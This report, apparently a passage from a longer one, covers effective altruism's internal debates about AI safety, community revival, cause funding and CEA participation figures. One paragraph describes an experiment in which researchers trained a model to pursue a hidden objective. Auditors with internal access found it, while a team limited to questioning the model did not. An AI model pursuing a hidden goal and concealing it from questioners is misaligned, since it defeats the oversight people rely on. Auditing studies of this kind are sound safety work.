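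One commenter doubted that the work would go well, because the newer fields offer even less feedback and mentoring than AI safety, so a beginner could easily push them in a bad direction. The commenter also thought effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. Nick Laing objected to MacAskill's complaint that the movement was "intellectually adrift", citing members' achievements, such as progress against factory farming and the $310 million that GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill said he was glad of these successes, but that doing a lot of good is not the same as doing the most good.

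MacAskill's agenda would probably attract philosophers, lawyers and political scientists who care about AI but don't want to do technical research. It would probably put off people who already find AI safety too speculative. In an eight-week introductory course like the one Banerjee took at Columbia, 30% is about two and a half weeks. If organisers took that time from poverty and animals, students who came for those causes would feel even less at home.

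### Reviving communities under the old name

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, is starting a project to revive in-person effective altruism communities. He does not object to a professional AI safety field that hires good people without asking what they think of Peter Singer. But he says this approach was an experiment until FTX collapsed, when so many people wanted to distance themselves from effective altruism that the approach became "the only lifeboat in a storm".

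Reardon thinks that narrow research jobs do not produce people who can work out for themselves what matters. When he asks the people he most admires how they started, they usually say they wanted to do good, read Singer and early 80,000 Hours articles, and argued about the ideas with others. This is weak evidence for his plan, because when many of them started, there was hardly any other way to do so.

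He doesn't want to measure success by how many participants get jobs at particular organisations, which he thinks discourages independent thought. He would rather judge it by whether they push back on his views in ways that impress him, though he would consider the project a failure if very few went on to ambitious work. An outside funder would find it hard to check the quality of that pushback. One commenter also doubted that a single programme could suit everybody, since half the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and half thinks it is overhyped. Reardon replied that a community should be where people form such views in the first place.

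#### The members who gain less

One member who does not work on AI safety replied that people like them gain less from the community, professionally and socially, than they did in 2022. At conferences they mostly talk to people who can't help with their work, some of whom look down on it. The member mentioned Forethought, a research organisation that MacAskill helps to lead. It used to fund dozens of doctoral students in many fields to study how to do the most good, and now concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI. The member argued that someone with time for two conferences a year may do better to choose two on global health.

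The member also said that funding for projects outside AI had "dried up", but another commenter showed that this was wrong. The amount moved by Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give, rose from $25 million in 2022 to $140 million in 2024. Of 148 jobs that the career advice organisation Probably Good had listed in four days, only 10 were in AI safety. The member admitted exaggerating, but said there still seemed to be fewer fellowships and small grants for individuals than five years earlier. The other commenter named several programmes that were open. Even if the commenter was right about all of them, more funding for malaria work would not make a conference more useful to the people who do it.

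Reardon conceded that the people who run the main Coefficient-funded recruiting organisations, CEA and 80,000 Hours, have mostly lost interest in views about causes that leave out transformative AI. But he thought effective altruism had never been much use professionally to established specialists, and that it instead helps people choose a field when they are young and stay motivated and informed afterwards. The member suggested that the community could be less like a professional society and more like a congregation or a debating team, and Reardon liked both ideas.

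His project would probably attract students who enjoy arguing about how to do good, whatever cause they favour, and older members who miss having company. It would do little for busy specialists, and the name would keep some people away. One commenter logged in to the EA Forum for the first time in four years to call the movement a "creepy cult".

### Were the people worried about AI right?

In 2026 the journalist Dylan Matthews, now at Coefficient Giving, explained what he had learned from dismissing AI in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were about to transform the world, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, or have less reason to try. He also has much more trust in the people who expected transformative AI. For example, at the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford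 made forecasts for AI in 2025 that were very accurate, except that AI companies earned far more than either expected.

The AI safety community was right that AI would become powerful quickly, and that should count in favour of its next forecasts. It should count for less than it first seems to, because it is easy to pick out successful forecasters afterwards. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose similar speculation went badly wrong. He claims only that the AI safety community was right to take seriously the possibility that AI is dangerous, not that it was right about how dangerous AI is.

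A commenter called Henry accepted that effective altruists had been right about AI progress but asked whether their work had made anyone safer. He argued that AI companies would have studied their systems anyway, because customers want reliable products. He thought that effective altruism might have achieved more by sticking to malaria nets and hen welfare.

#### An argument about interpretability

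Another commenter offered interpretability as an example of success, and linked to an experiment in which researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. A fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. Henry compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, because the researchers had planted the problem themselves. The experiment shows that the tools can work on a known kind of fault, and that outside testers may need more than ordinary access. It doesn't show that the tools would catch a fault nobody had planned, or that effective altruists sped up the tools' development.

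A former researcher at Giving What We Can defended the movement more broadly, crediting it with more and better-staffed government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and programmes that train people for the field. Someone replied that these were steps towards safety, not safety itself. He agreed, but said that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is fair, but it also means the most important evidence does not exist yet. Ben Stewart raised the possibility that early warnings about AI had made the race between companies start sooner, in which case the movement could have made things worse even if it was right about the technology.

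The participants also argued about how a short future would affect other causes. One said that bed nets look much less valuable if AI kills everyone within a few years. Another answered that a net only lasts three years anyway. A third pointed out that the usual estimates assume the children a net saves will live full lives and earn more for 40 years. Averting a death would still matter in a short future, but the estimated benefit would be much smaller. This gives global health supporters a reason to care about AI safety even if they never work on it.

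### Work that joins the causes

Some funders and researchers are already studying what AI means for poor people and for animals. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* invited proposals until 21 August 2026 on what would change if AI transformed the wider economy or medical research, and offered $10 million to $30 million in total. It excluded new AI tools for clinics or schools, which Coefficient Giving funds separately, and catastrophic risks, which another of its funds covers.

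For example, AI may speed up drug design much more than clinical trials. Poor countries would then need places to run trials and officials able to approve treatments, and both take years to develop. AI may also replace call centre workers and programmers in countries that hoped to grow rich by exporting services. Their governments would collect less tax on wages just as more people needed help. Grants could fund a quarterly survey of jobs in exposed industries and a study of other ways for these countries to raise tax revenue.

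The sum is small compared with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has promised to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. But the call may reach people the movement usually misses. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* recommended it to the university's faculty, who could apply without any interest in effective altruism or human extinction.

Animal advocates have gone further in building a field. About 550 people attended the third AI for Animals conference, which volunteers organised near San Francisco in 2025 for $74,000. *AI for Animals 2025 Bay Area Retrospective* lists talks on adding risks to animals to the EU's code of practice for AI, putting more pro-animal material into training data, and the danger that AI will lock in today's values. In a survey afterwards, 89% of respondents said the event was a better use of their time than the alternatives, though people who travel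 to such a conference are likely to be keen already.

Rethink Priorities plans to expand its teams for global health, animal welfare and comparing worldviews in 2027, partly to study new problems that transformative AI creates within those causes. MacAskill recommends something similar. The plan may also suit members who know a lot about health or animals, because they can respond to AI without changing careers.

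### Is the movement fading or becoming an AI movement?

*CEA is growing again* (2026), from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), gives the best recent figures on participation. CEA sorts people by how deeply they take part in its programmes, and counts anyone at a higher level in the lower levels too. The percentages below are calculated from CEA's counts, because a few of its published percentages do not match those counts.

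| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored effective altruism, for example through the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 | +23% |
| Took part repeatedly | 8,000 | 10,000 | +25% |
| Began to act on its principles | 3,900 | 4,900 | +26% |
| Made a significant contribution, usually through a job | About 2,250 | About 2,700 | +20% |
| Attended EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attended EAGx, a series of regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
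| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Read at least 20 forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

Some of this growth is recovery, since CEA's programmes had shrunk moderately in 2023 and 2024. Some comes from running more events, including nine introductory EA Summits in 2025, up from three. Costs rose only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). CEA aims for another 10 to 15% growth at each level in 2026.

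EA Global conferences have also been growing. The June 2025 conference in London had 1,596 attendees, 12% more than the year before, and *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) calls it the largest EA Global so far. In May 2026 David Solar (2026), one of the organisers, reported that the next London conference already had more applications than the 2025 one and looked likely to be bigger.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement is declining. But use of the EA Forum barely changed, which fits MacAskill's complaint that online debate has become dull. The figures also cannot show whether experienced members are leaving and being replaced by new ones.

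The claim that effective altruism is becoming an AI movement is harder to test, because CEA does not break its counts down by cause. It counts an AI safety researcher who goes to EA Global for the job interviews the same way it counts a malaria researcher.

What CEA has published about conference content is mixed. Speakers at the 2025 London conference included the development economist Rachel Glennerster, and one panel covered insect farming. The closing session, on effective altruism's relationship to AI safety, drew more than 400 people. On its page for the New York conference that October, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, CEA promised "the full range of causes". A team from MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group, attended the 2026 London conference and met people from the World Bank and the UK's AI safety institute. The team reported a lot of excitement about its work from people in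 AI economics and AI safety.

CEA's own funds are not currently weighted towards AI. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has supported AI safety, operated at a minimal level while CEA looked for someone to run it.

The forum gives a different impression. In *Is EA half AI*, a newcomer who had arrived through a workshop counted at least six threads about AI among the 11 on the front page. This is one visitor's count on one day, but it is already about the share of debate that MacAskill proposed. Someone replied that readers can hide posts on any topic in the forum's settings, but this doesn't help newcomers who leave before they find that option.

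A conference programme can also lean towards AI unintentionally. An organiser of one EAGx conference wrote that the team had failed to get the range of causes it wanted. The team had asked a colleague from AI safety to concentrate on finding AI speakers, while the person responsible for all the other causes had many other jobs. The organiser advised starting the search for speakers on other causes earlier than seems necessary.
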